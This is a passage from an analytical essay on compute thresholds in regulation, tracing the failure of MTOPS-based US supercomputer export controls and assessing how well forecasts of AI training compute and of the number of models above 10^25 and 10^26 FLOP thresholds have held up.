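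By May 1999, a Commerce advisory committee was reporting clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit then in force and two and a half times the one set in August 2000. GAO concluded that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. A perfect forecast of single-computer performance would not have prevented this problem. A different limit would not have helped much either, because one low enough to catch the parts of a cluster would have covered ordinary personal computers.

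MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It barely reflected how quickly a computer could move data between its processors and memory, so two machines with the same rating could perform very differently on a real task. Officials and industry representatives told GAO in 2000 that the measure was outdated, but Commerce explained in 2002 that replacing it required a change in the law.

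The replacement was adopted in December 2005 by members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary forum in which the United States and other countries coordinate export controls. Called adjusted peak performance, it counts additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, based on trillions of operations a second. The United States had switched by June 2006, when GAO again found, in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), that the president had not fully met the 1998 requirements. The new measure was still a theoretical peak speed, and critics of such a switch had objected that it merely replaced one measure of speed with another. The alternatives that Commerce's advisers had studied by 2000 did not solve the problem of clusters either.

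### Did the limits delay anyone?

Defenders of the limits could accept most of this and still argue that the limits delayed buyers. Goodman and colleagues wrote that an effective control makes buyers pay more, wait longer and manage without the manufacturer's help. For example, experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without the manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 also concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone high-performance computers.

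Tier 3 countries also could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, Johnson testified that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow US rules. This is the best evidence for defenders of the controls, and it counts against the Stanford group's claim that machines twice as fast were already beyond control.

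India's experience supports both sides, because the controls made its scientists wait but also helped to create a new supplier. India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, under safeguards that kept the country's other scientists from using it. Indian institutes responded by building their own machines from commercially available processors. They introduced the Param 8600 in 1992, and Param computers later went to customers abroad, including in Russia.

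By 2001 the licensing requirement blocked few sales. Commerce received 16 applications that year for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for China. It could still attach conditions on how buyers used the machines, but China decided when American officials could inspect them. More than 700 checks were outstanding in January 2002. The Defense Department had not completed the assessments that Congress required of how such exports affected US security, so defenders of the limits had no official estimate of how much delay the limits had caused.

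## How well have forecasts of AI training compute held up?

The Stanford projection for computer exports turned out too low in the long run, whereas forecasts of AI training compute have missed in both directions. The trend described in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), if extended to July 2025, overestimates the largest training run by a factor of almost 50,000. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) measured a slower trend, which underestimates that run by a factor of about 35. An estimate from 2024 came close, but it has been tested over little more than a year.

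The figures for checking these forecasts come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025.

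### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI reported in May 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown nearly twelvefold a year. The analysis covered only 15 systems. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017.

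OpenAI estimated compute from the model's design where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise from the chips and the training time, usually assuming 33% of peak speed. AlexNet's developers trained it for about five and a half days on two chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, which gives 5 × 10^17 FLOP at 33% of peak. Counting the operations directly gave a figure 7% lower. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

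*AI and Compute* did not forecast a figure for any particular year. It argued that nobody should be confident the trend would stop in the short term, because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It suggested that the trend could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive, though cost would eventually limit it. Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined how soon such growth would become unaffordable.

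The trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI published it. In April 2021, Alex Lyzhov reported in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once since 2018, compared with about ten times in the three years before that. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Returning to the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

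### How much the starting point matters

If compute starts at *C*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

*C* = *C*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

OpenAI's figures imply about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, which is 300,000 times AlexNet's compute. Grok 4 came out almost 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled about 27 times in that period, and the largest run in July 2025 would have used 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so compute doubled just under 12 times between the two models, or once every 7.9 months.

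But the eight-month figure is also an unreliable guide, because AlphaGo Zero was an unusual starting point. Most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and DeepMind spent far more on it than anyone else was spending on a model at the time. The amount of compute it used is also uncertain. Epoch AI's current table of models lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 230 times less than OpenAI's figures imply, and doesn't explain the difference. The next table shows the growth rate up to Grok 4 from several starting points, using Epoch's estimates except where stated.

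| Starting model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling time up to Grok 4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.1 months | 5.1-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero (OpenAI's figures) | October 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 7.9 months | 2.9-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero (Epoch's current figure) | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 4.7 months | 5.8-fold |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
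| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |

The fastest and slowest growth rates both start from AlphaGo Zero. Over five years, the growth they imply differs by a factor of more than 30, entirely because of disagreement about that model.

Epoch's revised figure also implies that OpenAI could have seen in 2018 that the slowdown had already begun. The revision makes Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, the largest training run of 2016 and 2017. From AlexNet to that system, compute doubled every 3.5 months, almost exactly as OpenAI found. But when OpenAI published 19 months later, the record was only about 30% higher.

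### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to early 2022, chosen mostly because they were highly cited, historically important or in notable use. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against publication date. To allow for errors, they resampled the data 1,000 times and multiplied each estimate by a random factor between one-half and two.

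Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of improvement in chips. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months. Sevilla and colleagues found a separate group of very large models, starting with an early version of AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1). They thought OpenAI and Lyzhov had reached such different results because each had little data and fitted a single trend where there were two.

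The researchers separated the large-scale models from the rest by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off. The large-scale group had only 16 models, and the researchers warned that its slower growth might be noise. When they looked only at record-setting models, training compute grew as fast after September 2015 as before.

Anyone forecasting frontier compute would probably have used the large-scale trend, which proved far too low within 13 months. The fitted line ended at 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022 and, when extended, gave about 2 × 10^24 for March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used roughly ten times as much. By July 2025 the line had reached 1.4 × 10^25, about one thirty-fifth of Grok 4's compute. Doubling every 5.7 months from the same starting point, the faster rate, would have given 1.2 × 10^26, about a quarter of Grok 4's compute. The separate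 large-scale trend therefore made the forecast for the largest models worse, which justified the researchers' doubts about the split.

### A forecast from limits

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long OpenAI's trend could continue. At Google's cloud rates, they estimated, GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million to train, and a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By October 2024 the next record-setting model would have cost as much as the Apollo program at its peak, scaled to today's economy, and by June 2026 it would have cost more than US GDP. Even if the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the trend would reach US GDP only 11 months later.

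Lohn and Musser also estimated that by December 2025, a model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. If they had underestimated the supply tenfold, that point would come only a year later. Developers also had to split large models across thousands of chips, and the traffic between chips slowed training. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

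Lohn and Musser were right about that, and their argument shows that a hard limit can rule out very fast growth even when the estimate of the limit is crude. The argument is much less useful for predicting the slower growth that would follow. They expected future progress to come more from efficient methods and less from scale, and advised governments to favor training researchers over outspending rivals on computing power. The compute used in the largest training run in Epoch's table grew about 250-fold between 2021 and July 2025, or a little under fivefold a year, which none of their limits ruled out.

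One of the paper's side calculations was fairly accurate. It assumed that GPT-4 would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and estimated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. Epoch estimates that training the real GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Forecasts from budgets and chip supply

A forecaster can also estimate future compute from how much developers will spend and how much computation a dollar will buy. Ajeya Cotra did this for Open Philanthropy in 2020, in a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra's central forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years and the price of computation halving every two and a half. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to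 train. Cotra's forecast was about twice that, which is a good result after five years, given that OpenAI's trend had stalled when Cotra was writing.

Cotra's path is further from the recent trend after 2025, when its two rates combine to give growth of 1.9-fold a year, compared with Epoch's fivefold. By 2030 the two projections would differ by a factor of more than 100. It is too early to tell which is closer, but Cotra wanted a path that could continue for decades, and spending can't grow at its recent rate for that long.

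*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a compute forecast based on chip production. It projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year and reach ten times its March 2025 level by December 2027. The first check is encouraging, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

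The scenario was less accurate about individual training runs, judging by public information. Its fictional leading company had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025 and was building data centers for 10^28 FLOP runs. No run known to Epoch had reached 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The supply of chips seems to have been easier to forecast than how much computing power a company would use to train one model.

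### The fivefold trend and its first real test

Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute as the baseline for future expectations. Its researchers tested these rates against the past by projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Fourfold growth gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP and fivefold growth gave 3 × 10^25, while their estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10^25.

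That was an easy test because GPT-4 was among the models used to find the growth rate. A forecaster who had only data from before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extended to July 2025, those rates give a range of 1.2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 falls inside that range, but the top is 50 times the bottom. A legislator using that range in 2020 could not have known whether the largest run by 2025 would just pass 10^26 FLOP or reach 60 times that.

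The estimated growth rate also depends on which models the analyst leaves out. Epoch AI found that compute at the frontier had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 when it excluded two AlphaGo programs, and 3.3-fold when it included them. Over five years, the higher rate projects more than three times as much compute as the lower one.

Grok 4 was a fairer test of the trend because it came out after the analysis. The largest training run at the end of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year from that point, the largest run in July 2025 would use 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, which is within that range. This is the best result of any published trend, though the horizon was only about 14 months.

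It is unclear how well the forecasts have held up since then. The same growth rates give roughly 2 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2026, four to eight times the largest run then known. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without disclosing their size. They probably have the hardware to do so. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, it would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days. Some outside analysts estimate from data-center capacity that a few 2026 models have passed 10^27 FLOP, but these are guesses.

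Even the known figures are mostly estimates. When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI infers it from the hardware and training time, or from leaks and benchmark scores. It labels these estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If the figure for Grok 4 were off by up to a factor of 3, annual growth since GPT-3 could be from 3.4-fold to 5.2-fold. A factor of 30 is more than two years of growth at the fivefold rate, so in the worst cases nobody outside the company can tell in which year a model was first trained with a given amount of compute.

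### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model took around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If that pattern had held, GPT-5 would have needed at least 10^27 FLOP. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 followed in August and took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

The main reason was a change in where extra compute helped most. Developers had typically spent 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds and solves problems. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason step by step made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, these methods could cut the pre-training spending needed for the same overall performance from $200 million to $20 million, with post-training spending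 unchanged at $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and additional specially prepared training data, and competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, and the company also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users.

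OpenAI's total use of compute still grew. Its spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. But the final training run had become a smaller part of the total, which a forecast of the company's computing budget would not have shown.

The decrease counted against forecasts based on product generations. In You's view, releasing a model 100 times larger every two years is unrealistic, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, since that requires roughly fivefold annual growth. The decrease did not refute the trend for the largest run, because xAI had released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. But the largest model was no longer the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most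 state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, returning to the old pattern of larger runs. Epoch reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute, after which developers could expand post-training only by making the whole run larger. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by mid-September 2026, but no accepted public estimate put GPT-6's training compute above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 was still the largest known run. Epoch's Josh You had also predicted that nobody would complete a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

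### What the growth consists of

Training compute grows when developers use more chips, faster chips or longer runs. Epoch AI measured how much each has contributed since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |

Multiplied together, these components give growth of 3.6-fold a year. Epoch directly estimates that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year over the same period, and it attributes the difference to gaps in the data. The breakdown matters for forecasting because each component faces a different limit.

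Run length will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to reach a limit. A developer who trains for too long ends up with a model built on old chips and methods, and a rival who starts later with better ones can finish first. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Runs have been lengthening 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a one-year limit instead, which runs would reach around 2029. If run length stops growing and nothing else changes, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. After five years, the largest run would use about 580 times as much compute as today's, compared with 3,125 times on the old trend.

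Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and they have done so before. Google used 800 chips for a large run in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. However, production limits the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as bottlenecks in 2025. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

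If a company's compute grows fivefold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, its share of that supply doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI could double that share about three times before it needed all of the world's AI compute. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the total supply. It could still devote a larger share of its compute to a single training run, but that share is also limited.

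Money is a softer limit because it depends on what investors expect. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, which together account for fivefold annual growth in compute. If Grok 4's cost of about $500 million kept rising at that 3.5-fold rate, the largest run in late 2027 would cost about $10 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of only $1 billion to $3 billion per model for that date, so those forecasters appear to expect a slowdown. Power may also become a constraint. Human Progress quotes an Epoch study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, which found that power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. On that trend, the largest supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

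According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), growth at current rates is technically feasible until around 2030, without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy, though companies may choose to build less. Projections beyond 2030 vary widely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) projects three growth rates from about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Growth of 3.5-fold a year, the average since AlexNet in its data, leads to 10^31.4 FLOP in 2035. Tenfold annual growth leads to 10^35.5 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much.

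## How many models will a fixed compute threshold cover?

A regulator could not work out how many models will cross a fixed threshold from a forecast of the largest training run alone, even a perfect one. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated that number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, the figure in the Californian and New York laws. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. On either forecast, a threshold that covered a handful of models at first would cover dozens or hundreds within a few years. The forecasts are hard to check against actual counts because developers of the largest models now publish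 few details about training.

### From total compute to a count of models

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute that AI uses and divide it up until they reach individual models:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, and 6.3-fold, the growth in total training compute in Epoch AI's database from 2017 to 2023. The lower rate gets three times the weight, which Kumar and Manning admit is a subjective choice.
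2. Training of released models takes 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Experiments and inference take the rest.
3. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, with a median of about 16%.
4. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest run get roughly 90% of the training compute. Those in the next tenfold range down get about 9%, and so on.
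5. A program draws models at random from each size range until they use up its compute, then counts the models above each threshold.

The fourth step comes from a regularity in the 2017–2023 data. If *m* is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, the share of training compute that went to models of that size or smaller was close to

*A*(*m*) = *m*^*k*

with *k* between 0.9 and 1.1. When *k* is 1, models no bigger than a tenth of the largest get a tenth of the compute.

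Kumar and Manning ran the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
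| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

### Why the largest run's share matters

If the largest run uses 50% of a year's training compute, there can be at most two runs of that size that year. If it uses 5%, there can be up to twenty.

The share also affects the number of smaller models, because the size ranges are relative to the largest run. Suppose the year's training compute is *T* and the largest run uses a share *s* of it. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest get about 0.9*T*. A typical one uses *sT*/√10, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The number of such models is therefore roughly

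*N* ≈ 0.9*T* ÷ (*sT*/√10) ≈ 2.8/*s*

That makes about 56 models if *s* is 5%, and between five and six if it is 50%. The next tenfold range down holds about the same number, because its models are a tenth of the size and share a tenth of the compute.

*T* cancels out, so under these assumptions growth in compute doesn't change how many models are near the frontier. It moves the frontier further above a fixed threshold, so more models fall between the two. At the median share of 16%, *N* is about 18. Growth of 4.1-fold a year raises the frontier by 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the number of new models above the threshold should rise by about 11 each year. Kumar and Manning's medians for the 10^25 threshold are fairly close to this: 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total number of models above the threshold grows by more each year, but more slowly than it would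 under exponential growth.

The largest model's share of a year's training compute is hard to predict. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute that Epoch AI's database records for 2020, while Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, accounted for 15%. Kumar and Manning discarded a value of 78% for 2018 as an outlier. They favored smaller shares in their forecast because they expected newcomers such as xAI and Mistral to join the established companies at the frontier. If every share between 5% and 50% is instead equally likely, the median number of models covered by a 10^25 threshold in 2028 falls from 165 to 137.

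### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI first projected the largest training run, then how many models there would be and how far below the largest they would fall in compute. Three of its six inputs determine the size of the largest run: the cost of the computing cluster, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run. For example, a $3 billion cluster at $36,000 per H100 chip, including servers and networking, has about 83,000 chips. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, they perform 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. These are roughly Epoch's starting values for 2025.

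The other inputs are the number of notable models per year, the number of those models that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of model sizes since 2010. Epoch AI adjusts that distribution to match the projected number of models near the top, then draws models from it. It varies three inputs to make the scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
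|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario mostly continues past trends, including 4.6-fold annual growth in the size of the largest training run. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending. The aggressive scenario assumes investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. Epoch AI had to halve its top investment figure, from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, after adding up the electricity that all the training runs would need. Even then, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training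 in 2030, while most forecasts put total AI power demand at around 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI considers this scenario plausible but unlikely, so the figure of 528 is better treated as an upper bound than as a basis for planning.

In the first few years, the number of models above 10^26 depends most on how many are close in size to the largest one. By 2030, the total number of models and the distribution of their sizes matter more, because 10^26 is by then an ordinary size. That distribution has varied a lot, and using the 2017 distribution instead of the 2010 one can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

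Epoch's median forecast for the start of 2027 is 30 models, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. For the start of 2028, the medians are 80 and 47, respectively. The early agreement only modestly supports either forecast, because both rely on the same database of past models.

### What counts as one model

Epoch AI's forecast counts training runs, and it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. A law may count them differently. Epoch AI cites EU guidelines that treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. As developers use more compute for post-training, more variants of the same base model could count as legally separate models.

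Kumar and Manning say the number of regulated models could also be lower than their count, because the EU doesn't regulate models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and strict rules might discourage some releases. It could be higher if the law also covers companies that modify someone else's model. Neither forecast includes models that developers never announce, although California's law covers the developers of those models too.

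Fewer companies than models exceed the threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. A regulator that reviews one safety framework per company needs a forecast of the number of developers, which Epoch AI recommended as future work.

### Checking the forecasts against known models

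The mid-2025 list of 33 models fits Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 well. Epoch AI had counted 24 models at the end of 2024, and its *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two a month that year. At that rate, the list would have grown to about 45 models by the end of 2025, which matches the median forecast.

But the figure of 33 was uncertain. Epoch AI rated its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the models and had no numerical estimate for eight. It included OpenAI's o1 and o3, for instance, because they performed well, OpenAI had enough chips, and both were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If either was a further-trained version of a model already on the list, it would not count separately under the forecast's definition. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above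 it.

Several of the compute estimates came from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models were within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold.

There is much less evidence about the 10^26 threshold. Public estimates put only about four models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4. The last two are doubtful. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, though Epoch has also estimated it at 2.1 × 10^26. The list's estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, was speculative, and a table Epoch published in August 2026 has no figure for that model.

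Four is well below Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 for the end of 2026, and below Epoch's conservative scenario. But it is a minimum, because the August table has no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.3 Beta. If eight undisclosed training runs passed 10^26, the total would be 12, the bottom of the range. The leading developers have enough chips for eight such runs, but a new flagship model doesn't have to be that large. GPT-5, for example, is listed in the table at 6.6 × 10^25, though that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30.

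Even when a model's design is published, it may be unclear whether the model exceeds a threshold. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Recent counts are also too low because some models are added late. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent ones within days, but others can take months, so Kumar and Manning left the 2024 data out when they fitted their model.

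The database's filter for notable models also leaves out some models above a compute threshold. In spring 2025, a model qualified as notable if it had over 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, had over a million monthly users, set a new record on a benchmark, or was historically important. Most models near the frontier meet at least one of these criteria, but smaller ones often don't. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. As 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the frontier, a count of notable models will miss more of the models above that threshold.

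The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 possible ones in April 2024. In May 2025 the count was 324, about twice the combined total, though some of the increase may come from better searching.

Epoch AI has since tightened the filter. By June 2026 a model needed over 5,000 citations, and the minimum cost had become the greater of $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so the minimum is $5 million, which a 10^25 FLOP run still passes easily. If a future run costs $10 billion, the minimum will rise to $100 million, and many models above 10^25 FLOP will fail the test. Anyone who scores the 2025 forecasts in 2028 will need to apply the old filter.

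The European Commission could make a better count for the EU market from the notifications it receives.

### How well the forecasters tested their methods

Kumar and Manning checked their model by retrodiction, running it on the years 2020 to 2023. All 24 observed counts they compared fell within their 90% intervals. They overstate this result when they call it considerable evidence that the intervals for future years will hold. They had used data from 2017 to 2023 to choose the model's growth rate, its size distribution and the range for the largest run's share, so the test years had already shaped the model. Four of the 24 cases were also trivial, since no AI model had reached the threshold and their program predicted none.

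Kumar and Manning's intervals also leave out the effect of the notability filter. When they tried to correct for it by giving smaller models more of the compute, with *k* between 0.5 and 0.7, the 2028 median for the 10^25 threshold rose from 165 to 359, which is above the top of the interval they report. The median for 10^26 rose less, from 81 to 113.

In a more demanding test, Epoch AI fitted its model to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. About 20 models above 10^25 appeared in 2024, so the method gave a usable rough count five years ahead. However, the test extended the compute trend directly and did not check the investment inputs behind the three scenarios.

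Later evidence casts doubt on Kumar and Manning's assumption that 40% of AI compute would go to training released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending, the figures were 12% and 23%. The share of all compute must be lower still, because these budgets exclude the cost of serving users. Spending is an imperfect guide to FLOP, since final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, but the gap between these figures and 40% is large.

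The effect on the count may be moderate. If training compute is a quarter of what Kumar and Manning assumed, each model in their forecast would be trained with a quarter as much compute. At growth of 4.1-fold a year, that delays the counts by about one year, so the forecast would reach 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2027 instead of 2026. The delay would be smaller if they overestimated total compute by less than fourfold, or underestimated it.

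### Counts for a threshold that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models will be covered by frontier-connected thresholds, which are set relative to the largest training run so far. In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months, and the rule applies to any model released in the next three months that used more than a tenth of that model's training compute. With Grok 4 as the largest known model, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

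The number of new models within one order of magnitude stays nearly level in this forecast, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The median is 6 to 8 within half an order of magnitude and 20 to 24 within one and a half. The intervals are wide, with the 90% interval for one order of magnitude in 2028 running from 7 to 35.

This stability follows largely from the assumptions. *N* depends on the largest run's share and not on total compute, so the count stays level as long as the share does. Kumar and Manning used the same range of shares for every year from 2025 to 2028. The actual count varied much more, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

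The number near the frontier changes over time in Epoch's scenarios. It grows about 11% a year in the median scenario and reaches 11 in 2030, compared with 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. A regulator with a frontier-connected threshold could therefore worry less about how fast compute grows, but would still have to forecast how many companies can afford to train near the frontier.

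## Can capability be forecast, and does it follow from training compute?

Even a regulator who knew how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP would not know what those models could do. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would grow, and training compute has been an inconsistent predictor of them. The Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 included some of the most capable in the world, but according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of them used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

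### How forecasts of capability have scored

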